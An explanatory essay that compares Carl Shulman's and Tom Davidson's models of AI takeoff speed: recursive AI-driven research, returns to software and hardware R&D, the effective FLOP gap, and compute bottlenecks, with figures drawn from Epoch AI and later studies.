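# How Carl Shulman's and Tom Davidson's accounts of AI takeoff agree and differ

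## The two accounts and how one grew out of the other

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the economy to being able to do all the cognitive work that people do. Forecasts of its length range from days to decades. Much of the disagreement is about one mechanism. People build AI, so an AI that could do that work would speed up the development of its successors. Carl Shulman was putting numbers on this mechanism about ten years before Tom Davidson built a simulation of it in 2023.

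Shulman keeps a low profile, and his influence has come mostly through other people. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in June 2023, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and global health, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the episode, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel told listeners that many earlier guests had traced their biggest ideas to Shulman, especially on the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI.

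Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he had already studied whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. He uses the term AGI only for AI that can readily perform roughly 100% of those tasks as well as a human professional. In the long Part 1, *Takeoff speeds report*, he explains that a short takeoff leaves less time to notice warning signs or to do safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes one actor more likely to get decisively ahead.

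### The loop

When Shulman described the loop in 2023, people still did nearly all the work of improving AI. He estimated that low tens of thousands of people designed AI chips at Nvidia, more than 70,000 worked at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, and thousands or tens of thousands worked as AI researchers across the field. If an AI can do the job of one of these workers, doubling the available computing power lets two copies run instead of one, and they can work on different design problems. Better chips therefore enlarge the workforce that designs chips. Better algorithms do the same, because they let existing chips run more copies or more capable ones.

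Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Shulman added that the loop works only as far as AI supplies what the research needs. Any necessary input that AI doesn't supply eventually becomes a bottleneck.

Shulman and Davidson both treat software as the faster side of the loop because a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. Davidson builds this difference into his model by tracking the stock of chips separately from each year's production.

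To turn the loop into a forecast, one needs a measure of how far AI has come. Davidson uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He counts compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, and splits the total for the largest training run into three terms:

*effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP*

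The software term compares today's algorithms with those of 2020. It equals two if today's can train a given AI with half as many operations. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. In an example in *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year while software and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. Davidson compounds growth continuously, so it roughly triples every year and rises a millionfold in about 13 years.

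Shulman uses the same three terms. In the interview with Patel, he quoted estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training budgets were doubling about every six months, algorithmic efficiency in under a year, and hardware efficiency in about two years. Combined, these rates give at least three and a half doublings a year, or more than a tenfold increase.

He also warned that the terms are not cleanly separate. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and a larger model can get more out of each chip. Both gains look like software progress, but neither would have happened without the extra hardware. Davidson concedes that his framework has a related weakness. It assumes that older algorithms could have done whatever newer ones do if given more compute, and that the compute required falls gradually. In practice, the first algorithm to reach a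 new capability often needs orders of magnitude less compute than any earlier algorithm would have.

### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, goes round the loop again and again in small steps of time. One step runs as follows.

1. The model multiplies the three terms to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It converts that number into a share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them. A task counts as automated only if there is also enough compute to run AIs in place of everyone who does it, though that condition seldom holds automation back.
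3. Automation raises the amount of work done in software research, in hardware research and in the economy at large. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, while AIs do the automated tasks in far greater volume than people did.
4. The extra research improves algorithms and raises FLOP per dollar. The larger economy has more money to spend on chips. The model updates all three terms and starts again.

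Growth in effective compute therefore helps in two ways. Larger training runs produce AI that can take over more tasks, and more AIs can work on each task that AI has already taken over.

Davidson also assumes that companies and governments "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and from then on increase the money and people they put into AI much faster. The effects of human investment and automation multiply, so if each doubles the input to hardware research, the total is four times as large. Automation also raises spending on chips by speeding up economic growth. If it lifts the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

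Epoch AI did the programming and ran the simulations, including one that drew 10,000 sets of parameter values to show how much the answer varies with the uncertain inputs. It also built a website for the report, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where visitors can enter their own values for each parameter and see the results.

### Who took what from whom

Davidson opens his acknowledgements by thanking Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". Shulman said in June 2023 that Davidson's report grew out of his own earlier work, that he advised on it, and that Davidson carried the work forward. Davidson clearly built on Shulman's ideas, but it is less clear which ones, because he does not list them.

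Part 1 contains two more specific credits. One is in an appendix on the advantages AI researchers would have over human ones, where Davidson writes that "Paul and Carl think a 1000X speed-up is possible", meaning that one AI could do a thousand years of thinking in a year. He gives no surnames, but the only Paul and Carl in his acknowledgements are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Shulman.

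Davidson counts this as only a tenfold gain over a thousand people working for one year. Researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's effort, and he roughly estimates that a thousand of them get about a hundred times as much done as one. A single researcher thinking a thousand times faster avoids the duplication and gets a thousand times as much done. He then multiplies the tenfold gain by three because AIs need no sleep or leisure, and by two for better motivation. He puts the resulting factor of 60 into the model as a one-off advantage of AGI in research.

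The other credit is for an experiment. Christiano had worried that much software progress consists of adapting algorithms to ever larger computers. If so, progress would slow sharply once AIs had to improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. He and Shulman commissioned a test comparing two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, at an old and a new level of computing power. If he was right, Stockfish's lead should be larger at the new level.

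The result depends on the measure used. Stockfish's lead over Fritz in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, shrank from about 1,000 at the old level to about 800 at the new one. But its advantage in compute grew, from needing about 100 times less than Fritz for the same strength to needing about 500 times less. Davidson called the evidence ambiguous and lowered his probability that software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware from about 70% to about 65%.

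A parameter and a chess experiment are useful contributions, but hardly the "core ideas". A likelier candidate is the method Shulman told Patel he most wanted to highlight, which he calls input-output curves. It compares the growth in a technology's performance with the growth in the effort that went into it. He said he had done an early version about ten years before at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), using data mainly from Intel and the large chip manufacturers. Davidson's central parameter, the returns to research, comes from the same kind of comparison, but the link to Shulman is an inference from this resemblance. Davidson presents the method as the semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool of economists who study research, and does not attribute it to Shulman.

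Other influences on Davidson are easier to document. The largest is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (Bio Anchors), which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute would have been enough to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. The report already contains the effective compute identity. Cotra's median estimate was 10^35 FLOP, and Davidson multiplied this by ten because he thinks AGI is somewhat harder than transformative AI. His main extension was to add a lower threshold, for AI that can perform only some of the tasks, so that he could model the time between the two thresholds.

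Davidson also changed how the three terms grow. Bio Anchors mostly extrapolates past trends, while in Davidson's model software and hardware respond to research effort, and AI adds to that effort. With the same distribution over training requirements, his median date for AGI is 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. Part of that ten-year gap comes from his allowing larger spending on training, not from AI's contribution to research.

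Davidson adapted a task-based model of automation from the economics literature. He describes the result as "perhaps most similar to" a model that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2000, which indicates similarity more than derivation. His report is more loosely related to "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. The essay discusses qualitatively the extent to which better algorithms and faster hardware would feed back into AI progress, and Davidson thinks of his report as a quantitative framework for the same factors.

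Davidson did not adopt Yudkowsky's timescale. He has the impression that Yudkowsky expects takeoff within days or months, but he finds no argument in the essay for weeks rather than years. The closest is an analogy with uranium, where a pile goes from no chain reaction to a runaway one when its density rises just above the critical level. Davidson grants that this makes an abrupt takeoff conceivable, but he wants someone to show what would have to be true of AI for it to behave like uranium.

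### Shared sources

The order of events makes it unlikely that the two accounts were developed independently. In Part 1, Davidson cites the largest training run "as of July 2022", so the work was under way by then. He released a draft in early 2023. Patel's interview with Shulman appeared on 14 June 2023, and the final report followed on 27 June. Shulman had already advised on Davidson's model, which was meant to capture Shulman's view, before he explained that view at length in public.

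Agreement between Shulman and Davidson is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because they could easily share a mistake. Agreement between forecasters who start from different premises is more reassuring, because they would have had to make different mistakes to reach the same wrong answer.

They also use some of the same data. For the history of chips, both draw on "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For software, both use Tamay Besiroglu's study of how fast the number of AI researchers has grown, along with measurements of algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. If progress on ImageNet was unusually fast for AI research, it raised both men's raw estimates. The institutions behind their work overlap too. Epoch AI, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, supplied the growth rates that Shulman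 quoted and the code that Davidson used.

Davidson's simulation tests part of Shulman's argument. The explosive feedback loop Shulman describes might have died out once Davidson gave each step a number and added limits on spending, machinery and chip production, but in most of his runs it did not. However, Davidson assumes in every run that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later software progress only reduces the amount needed, so running more simulations can't test those assumptions.

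## How much each round of research speeds up the next

Research gets harder with each doubling of performance, but once AIs do the research, each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. Shulman and Davidson both think the workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times a technology's performance doubles each time the total research put into it doubles.

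### When progress accelerates

*Takeoff speeds report* works through a case with 1,000 AGIs that improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose they take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. If r is above 1, software becomes more than twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run more than 2,000 AGIs. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, but more than twice as many AGIs are doing it, so it takes less than a year. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless someone adds chips.

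The reasoning comes from the semi-endogenous growth model. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses this version:

*growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ*

A is the efficiency of the technology, E is the current research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. λ reflects the penalty for working in parallel. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year if λ = 1, but less than that if λ is lower, because some work is duplicated. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

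Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1.

Davidson leaves the parallel-work penalty (λ) out of r, so strictly his condition is that r × λ exceeds 1. This makes little practical difference because historical data determine only the product, so anyone who assumes a heavier penalty also has to assume a higher r.

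In Davidson's model, each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. At r = 1 the effort doubles, so a doubled workforce needs the same time as before. At r = 2 the effort rises by only 41%, so a doubled workforce finishes in 71% of the time.

### Returns in hardware

Shulman took his hardware figures from the study by Bloom and colleagues. He told Patel that over the period it covers, computing per dollar rose a millionfold while the research input rose 18-fold. Those increases are about 19.9 and 4.2 doublings, so computing per dollar doubled about 4.8 times for each doubling of research input. Shulman argues that if a millionfold increase in computing ran AIs that could replace the engineers, it would make an 18-fold increase in the workforce trivial. This is his answer to people who read the 18-fold rise as a sign that progress will run out.

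Davidson calculated that r was 6.7 from 1970 to 2018, with a value of 7.1 up to 2008 and 4.3 after that. For GPUs, the type of chip that now trains most AI, he got 5.2 from 2006 to 2022. He uses 5.2 as the current value, and his model lowers it towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

Shulman and Davidson both start from Bloom and colleagues' data but measure research input differently. Shulman uses the study's measure, which divides spending by the pay of a high-skilled worker to give roughly the number of researchers the money could hire in a given year. Davidson adjusts spending only for inflation and adds up all the spending to date. Skilled pay has probably risen faster than prices, so Davidson's measure grows slightly faster, which on its own would make his r lower than Shulman's.

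Davidson's r is higher because he uses a larger figure for the growth in computing performance. Compounded over 48 years, his growth rates imply that research input rose about 44-fold and FLOP per dollar about a hundred-billion-fold, whereas Shulman's performance figure is only a millionfold. Patel described the study's measure as transistor density rather than computing per dollar, which may account for much of the gap. The difference hardly matters for the argument about acceleration, since all these values of r are far above 1.

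### Returns in software

The software data are much weaker. For research input, Davidson used Besiroglu's counts of researchers who published machine learning papers, weighted by scientists' pay in each country. Adjusted for inflation, this input grew about 20% a year in computer vision between 2012 and 2020, 36% in language processing and 42% in machine learning on graphs. For output, he used the finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 52% a year. Dividing 52 by 20 gives an r of about 2.5.

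Davidson then halved this estimate to 1.25, for two reasons. Researchers working on image recognition get quick, clear feedback, and he expects slower progress on something nobody has done before, such as training AGI. He also suspects that people measure progress mostly in the areas where it is fast. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that the right discount is a half, a number Davidson took from Cotra's report. His simulations allow for anything from 0.8 to 5.

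Shulman told Patel that each doubling of software might take 25% to 35% more effort than the last, which means an r between about 2.3 and 3.1. Davidson's r of 1.25 implies 74% more effort, but his figure before halving, 2.5, implies 32%, which is within Shulman's range. Shulman had just been describing Davidson's model when he gave the range, so he may well have been using the same estimate without halving it. If so, their main numerical disagreement about software is about how well image recognition represents AI research as a whole.

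The disagreement compounds over successive doublings. Suppose AIs do all the research, the first doubling of software takes one month, and progress faces no limits and no penalty for working in parallel. If each doubling needs 30% more effort than the last but has twice the workforce, it takes 65% as long, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 1/(1 − 0.65), or about 2.9 months. If each needs 74% more effort, it takes 87% as long as the last, and the total is about 7.7 months. Neither man publishes these totals, which are calculated here from their figures.

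Both series take longer if adding researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns. Davidson roughly estimates that a thousand researchers get only a hundred times as much done as one, which corresponds to a λ of about two thirds. With that λ, the same r and the same first month, the totals become 4.0 and 11.3 months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect this problem to affect AIs less than people, because AIs can copy themselves and share databases, which makes them easier to coordinate.

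### How fast the first doubling is

The value of r determines how quickly the doublings shorten, but not how long the first one takes. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson makes a rough estimate of that time. He assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double software in about two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years, and that the same step will be 100 times harder by the time of AGI, so it will take 4 million researcher-years. If AGI takes 10^32 effective FLOP to train, a tenth of the computing power used for training could then run about 100 million AGIs.

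Dividing one number by the other gives a first doubling time of about two weeks, while Davidson's estimate is about a month. The calculation leaves out the parallel-work penalty, which would lengthen the doubling time, and the 60-fold advantage he gives AGI over human researchers, which would shorten it. In his simulations, software almost always doubles in less than six months by the time AGI arrives, whether or not r is above 1.

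Shulman and Davidson also assume different rates of software progress before AI helps much. Shulman starts from about eight months per software doubling and expects AI to cut this to four months, then two, and towards one by the time AI is broadly at human level. Davidson's model starts from a doubling time of 2.5 years, which he calls conservative because most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years.

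Davidson uses a faster figure elsewhere, when he argues that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. There he says that software is "already doubling roughly once per year" and that AGI would multiply research effort more than tenfold. If ten times the effort made progress ten times faster, a one-year doubling would shrink to about five weeks and a 2.5-year doubling to three months. His conclusion might still hold with the slower figure, but by a much smaller margin.

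### Why software goes first, and where it stops

Davidson's r for hardware is about four times his r for software, yet he and Shulman both expect software to lead. This is possible because r measures how many doublings each doubling of research produces, without including how long those gains take to arrive. A better algorithm takes effect at once, while Shulman expects the first chips of a new design to take a few months to produce.

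The cumulative research total, to which r applies, is also much harder to double in hardware, because the semiconductor industry has been spending heavily for decades. Davidson expects growth in annual spending on hardware research to rise from about 5% a year to 17% once companies and governments "wake up", but he calculates that the cumulative total would take more than ten years to start growing that fast. Software research is a smaller field, so a sudden supply of AI researchers would double its total much sooner.

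Shulman expects software doublings to get faster until the AIs run out of improvements that their hardware can use. He does not assume that the best possible software is far better than the human brain, apart from its ability to last longer, copy itself and run faster. Even so, he thinks AIs would be "wildly super intelligent" by the time these improvements run out. They would also be working on chips and robots, where results take longer.

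Davidson likewise expects r to fall as software approaches its limits, but thinks software could first improve by many orders of magnitude within months of AGI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, assumes 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Six orders of magnitude are about 20 doublings, which take 7.2 months in the series that adds up to 7.7 months. So if r held steady until close to the limit, the position of the limit would greatly affect how capable the AIs became but have very little effect on how long they took.

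### Later estimates of the returns

Epoch AI went on to estimate r in five areas of software. The best data came from Stockfish, the newer of the two programs in Christiano and Shulman's chess test. Its developers measure how much playing strength each update adds, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. For research input, it counted the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. In the other four areas it had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing papers. The central estimates, most of them as Eth and Davidson report them, were:

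| Area | What improved | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | Playing strength, converted into computing time | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Efficiency of solvers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | Efficiency of solvers | 3.5 |

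None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1. The standard error for Stockfish is 0.15, and the range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because its data are the best, although a chess program is a poor stand-in for a language model. Epoch concluded that r above 1 is very plausible for software, but that the evidence for a software-only explosion is not strong. Its own growth model, *GATE* (2025), uses returns of 1.25 based on this research, the same value Davidson reached by halving.

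Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the returns, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They start from Epoch AI's estimates and add an estimate for algorithms in general. The median improvement in algorithms' efficiency was 28% a year, while the programming workforce grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, an estimate they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

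Eth and Davidson also argue that the raw estimates are too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and none counts new abilities, only getting existing ones with less compute. They think each omission might justify raising r by up to a factor of two. Davidson applied a discount in 2023 instead, and both adjustments rest equally on judgement. Counting more kinds of progress should also mean counting the people who worked on them, which would raise the measured research input and offset some of the increase in r.

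Progress could still be fast if r fell just short of 1. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They think AI has recently been improving at roughly that pace from software and hardware combined. With r = 3 and the same first doubling, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

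### Fast progress and high returns

Most of these estimates compare progress with the number of researchers and leave out the compute available for experiments, which grew rapidly over the same years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that gains credited to better ideas may have depended on this extra compute. It also objects that existing estimates for AI measure how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently it can be run. Eth and Davidson partly address this objection with evidence from image recognition, where the two kinds of efficiency doubled at almost the same rate, every 16 and 15 months.

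The first objection is more damaging. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research and labour the remaining third. AIs improving software on a fixed stock of chips would increase only the labour. On those assumptions, the effective return falls about threefold, to below 1.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count compute as an input from the start. They calculate r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending.

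The measurements they collect show how uncertain the first of these rates is. One estimate for pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which means efficiency doubles about every 7.6 months. Two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, or doublings about every 6.6 and 3.6 months. A more sceptical study of pretraining finds 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. At the frontier, all the estimates are much faster than the 2.5-year doubling time in Davidson's model, and most are at least as fast as Shulman's eight months.

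But research effort has also grown quickly. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have risen two- to threefold a year, and the number of chips about 3.3-fold. If salaries are a third of research costs and compute is the rest, effort has roughly tripled each year. A threefold annual gain in efficiency then gives an r of only about 1, and a tenfold gain gives about 2. Shulman therefore looks closer on the speed of software progress, but Davidson's r of 1.25 looks closer than Shulman's 2.3 to 3.1 unless the tenfold estimate is right. These estimates are rough because companies publish little about how they divide their research budgets, and outsiders don't know how much compute they spend running AI researchers.

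Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is today, when AI does only part of the work. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents launched, the gain has been about 9% per point, and it has been rising.

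## What happens when AI can do only part of the research

Before AIs can do all of AI research, they will do some of it alongside people. Shulman and Davidson both expect progress to speed up while AI still has serious weaknesses, but they mark the start of the speedup differently.

### Two starting points

Shulman told Patel that what matters is how much AI helps. Fax machines may have made office workers 0.1% more productive, and nobody would expect explosive growth from that. He watches for AI that makes AI researchers 50% to 100% more productive, because its contribution is then approaching theirs. Software might then improve about twice as fast, and the resulting better AI might raise productivity by 200%.

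At this stage, AI could still be worse than people at much of the research. Shulman expects developers to use thousands of weak AIs in place of one worker, for example by generating many answers and taking a majority vote. AIs would also do useful work that no company would pay people to do, such as writing a billion programming problems to train the next model.

Shulman says fully human-level AI arrives "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". When he spoke, factories already made tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. He thinks that if each GPU ran an AI that matched the best people and never stopped working, it could do the work of 40 or more of today's researchers. The research workforce would then grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

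Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks across the whole economy. "Readily" means that replacing the workers would be profitable, that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough compute to run the AIs. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. AI might reach a 5% threshold through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world.

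### The effective FLOP gap

To estimate how long takeoff would last, Davidson starts with how much more effective compute it would take to train AGI than to train AI at the 20% mark. He calls this the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

The limits of existing AI show that the gap can't be arbitrarily large. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI is 10^36 FLOP. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the resulting AI could not do 20% of tasks, so the gap had to be smaller than about 11.5 orders of magnitude. He also thought that AI from a run 300 times larger would still be unable to do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

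Davidson uses language models to estimate the gap within that ceiling. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.

Comparisons between human brains suggest the gap is only one or two orders of magnitude of training compute. Among people, a 10% bigger brain is associated with roughly five more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" by his own account, to a brain ten times bigger and gets 120 extra points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger might need 100 times as much training compute, or only ten times as much if training scales like a human lifetime of learning. But AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's, so limited systems might automate many tasks, which would widen the gap.

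The gap could also be narrow because companies often have to redesign a job before AI can take over part of it. AI that can readily do 20% of tasks might then need to be nearly as capable as AI that can do them all. But the gap could be wide if the hardest tasks require training in which the AI thinks for a month about each example, while ten seconds is enough for easier ones. That alone would add about five orders of magnitude to the gap.

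None of this evidence measures the gap directly, but Davidson ranks the gap as the second most important parameter for takeoff speed, after the compute needed to train AGI. If that compute stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI that can do a fifth of the tasks arrives earlier and has more time to help.

### How much partial automation helps

Davidson divides research into many tasks. If AI takes over a share x of them, people move to the remaining tasks, and each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. If the AIs do just enough to keep pace on the automated tasks, total output rises by the same factor, which is the minimum gain.

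AIs can usually do far more than keep pace, because running extra copies is cheap. The value of the extra work depends on how far an abundance of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson represents this with a bottleneck parameter, ρ. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the unautomated tasks hold everything back. With unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, the gain is:

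*maximum gain = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)*

His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If AI automates half the tasks, people can do twice as much of the other half, so output at least doubles. Unlimited AI work on the automated half can multiply output by another four, so the total gain is between two and eight times. Automating 20% of tasks gives a gain of 1.25 to about 2 times, and automating 75% gives 4 to 64 times. These are immediate gains in research done per year, before the easier discoveries run out.

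These formulas let us convert Shulman's marker into a share of research tasks, which neither Shulman nor Davidson does. If AIs only keep pace, a 50% rise in productivity means AI has automated 33% of research tasks, and a 100% rise means 50%. With unlimited AI work, 13% and 21% are enough. Shulman's marker therefore corresponds to between 13% and 50% of research tasks.

Davidson's 20% lies within this range, but it refers to the whole economy, and he assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate. In one of his examples, AI that could automate 20% of economic tasks has already automated 40% of research tasks. Research productivity would then be at least 67% higher, so AI would already have reached Shulman's marker when Davidson starts measuring takeoff.

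*Takeoff speeds report* gives another threshold, the point at which AI adds more to the growth of research effort than new staff do. Davidson expects the human workforce in software research to grow at about 25% a year after companies "wake up" to AI's potential. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI reaches the threshold once it has automated about 25% of tasks. That calculation uses a version of the model without bottlenecks, and he suggests in a footnote that a threshold of 35% may be more realistic.

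### From the gap to the length of takeoff

Davidson begins with a toy model that leaves out AI's help with research. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 8 years.

The Full Takeoff Model adds further delays in expanding research and chip production, so the crossing takes about 12 years without automation. Allowing AI to automate research and other work cuts this to 5 years. Davidson rounds the speed-up to about 2.5 times, but its size is uncertain even within his own documents, because a table in *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years without automation for the same scenario.

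The median of the 10,000 simulations is shorter still, at about 3 years. Davidson discarded parameter combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the takeoff to about 4 years. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which shortened the takeoff by another year.

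He then adjusted the results by judgement to get his personal estimates. All the figures below are years from 20% to 100% of tasks:

| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, software and hardware research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

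Davidson's text gives the first 90th percentile as about 11 years. His personal range is wider than the simulated one in both directions, because a sudden jump in capabilities could let AI cross even a large gap very quickly, and because the simulations leave out delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving people to new work. Takeoff takes longer when measured by research tasks because AI may reach 20% of them earlier, when progress is still slow.

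All these figures end at AGI, not superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Davidson estimates that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year.

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, changed the parameters in the online version of the model. Most changes moved the dates without removing the explosion. It disappeared under the "conservative" preset, even with the parallel-work penalty and the bottleneck parameter reset to their normal values.

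Shulman's sequence of eight, four, two and one months gives software doubling times, so it is comparable to the doubling times in Davidson's simulations rather than to a three-year takeoff. The median doubling time in those simulations falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two to go, and 0.2 years (about two and a half months) with one to go. Davidson's model therefore reaches Shulman's starting pace of eight months only in the last two years before full automation, but by the end the two accounts give similar doubling times.

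Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude is about 13.3 doublings of effective compute. At the rate Shulman quoted in 2023, at least three and a half doublings a year, crossing it would take at most 3.8 years, even without any help from AI. But more than half of that growth came from training budgets, which could not keep doubling every six months for long.

### The work that AI cannot do

Patel objected that the slowest part of a project sets its pace. If progress at OpenAI depended on a few people like Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, automating everyone else's routine work might achieve little. Shulman saw "a lot of truth" in this. Researchers at leading labs had told him that AI helped little with the work they knew best and more with coding outside their specialty. But he argued that this help still freed time for the harder work, and that AI could do some tasks on such a scale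 that they came to matter more.

He added that stronger bottlenecks push more of the benefits towards the end, when AI can do the whole job. In the task model, the strongest possible bottleneck reduces the maximum gain to the minimum, 1/(1 − x), where x is the share of research automated. Automating half of research then doubles output, while automating 90% multiplies it by ten and 99% by a hundred. Slow progress during partial automation would therefore be weak evidence against a rapid final stage.

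Partial automation can also fail because the AI is unreliable. Shulman gave the example of a self-driving car with ten times a human's accident rate, which would cost far more to insure than it saved in wages. Patel pointed out that if only better AI can fix this, and AI has to be reliable before it can help improve AI, the feedback loop might never start. Shulman answered that people were already scaling up compute and other inputs very quickly, so AI would improve without the loop.

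*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar task model in which the bottleneck shrinks. Each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With Davidson's exponent of 3, each such improvement would raise the maximum gain by about 3μ%. Research could still accelerate with people as a bottleneck throughout, as long as AI kept taking over their tasks fast enough.

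The author leaves out experiments, which could hold back research even after AI automates all the thinking. Davidson includes them by assuming that physical compute performs a fixed share of the tasks in software research. A footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* says that the simulation omits this bottleneck, but the main text of both documents contradicts this, so the footnote may be out of date.

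If experiments account for a share c of research costs and ρ is −0.5, unlimited AI labour on a fixed stock of chips can multiply research effort by at most 1/c². That limit is 100 times if experiments are a tenth of costs, but only 2.25 times if they are two thirds, the weight that a post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave to compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiment compute. They gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how much the firms shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to staff. The elasticity of substitution, which they estimated, is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and below 1 if both are needed. Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of two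 thirds.

Whitfill and Wu's first model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow a software explosion if the returns to research are high enough. Their second model counts how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. As those AI models grow, each experiment needs more compute. The second model gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require discoveries to get easier as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because even a fixed human workforce could then produce an explosion.

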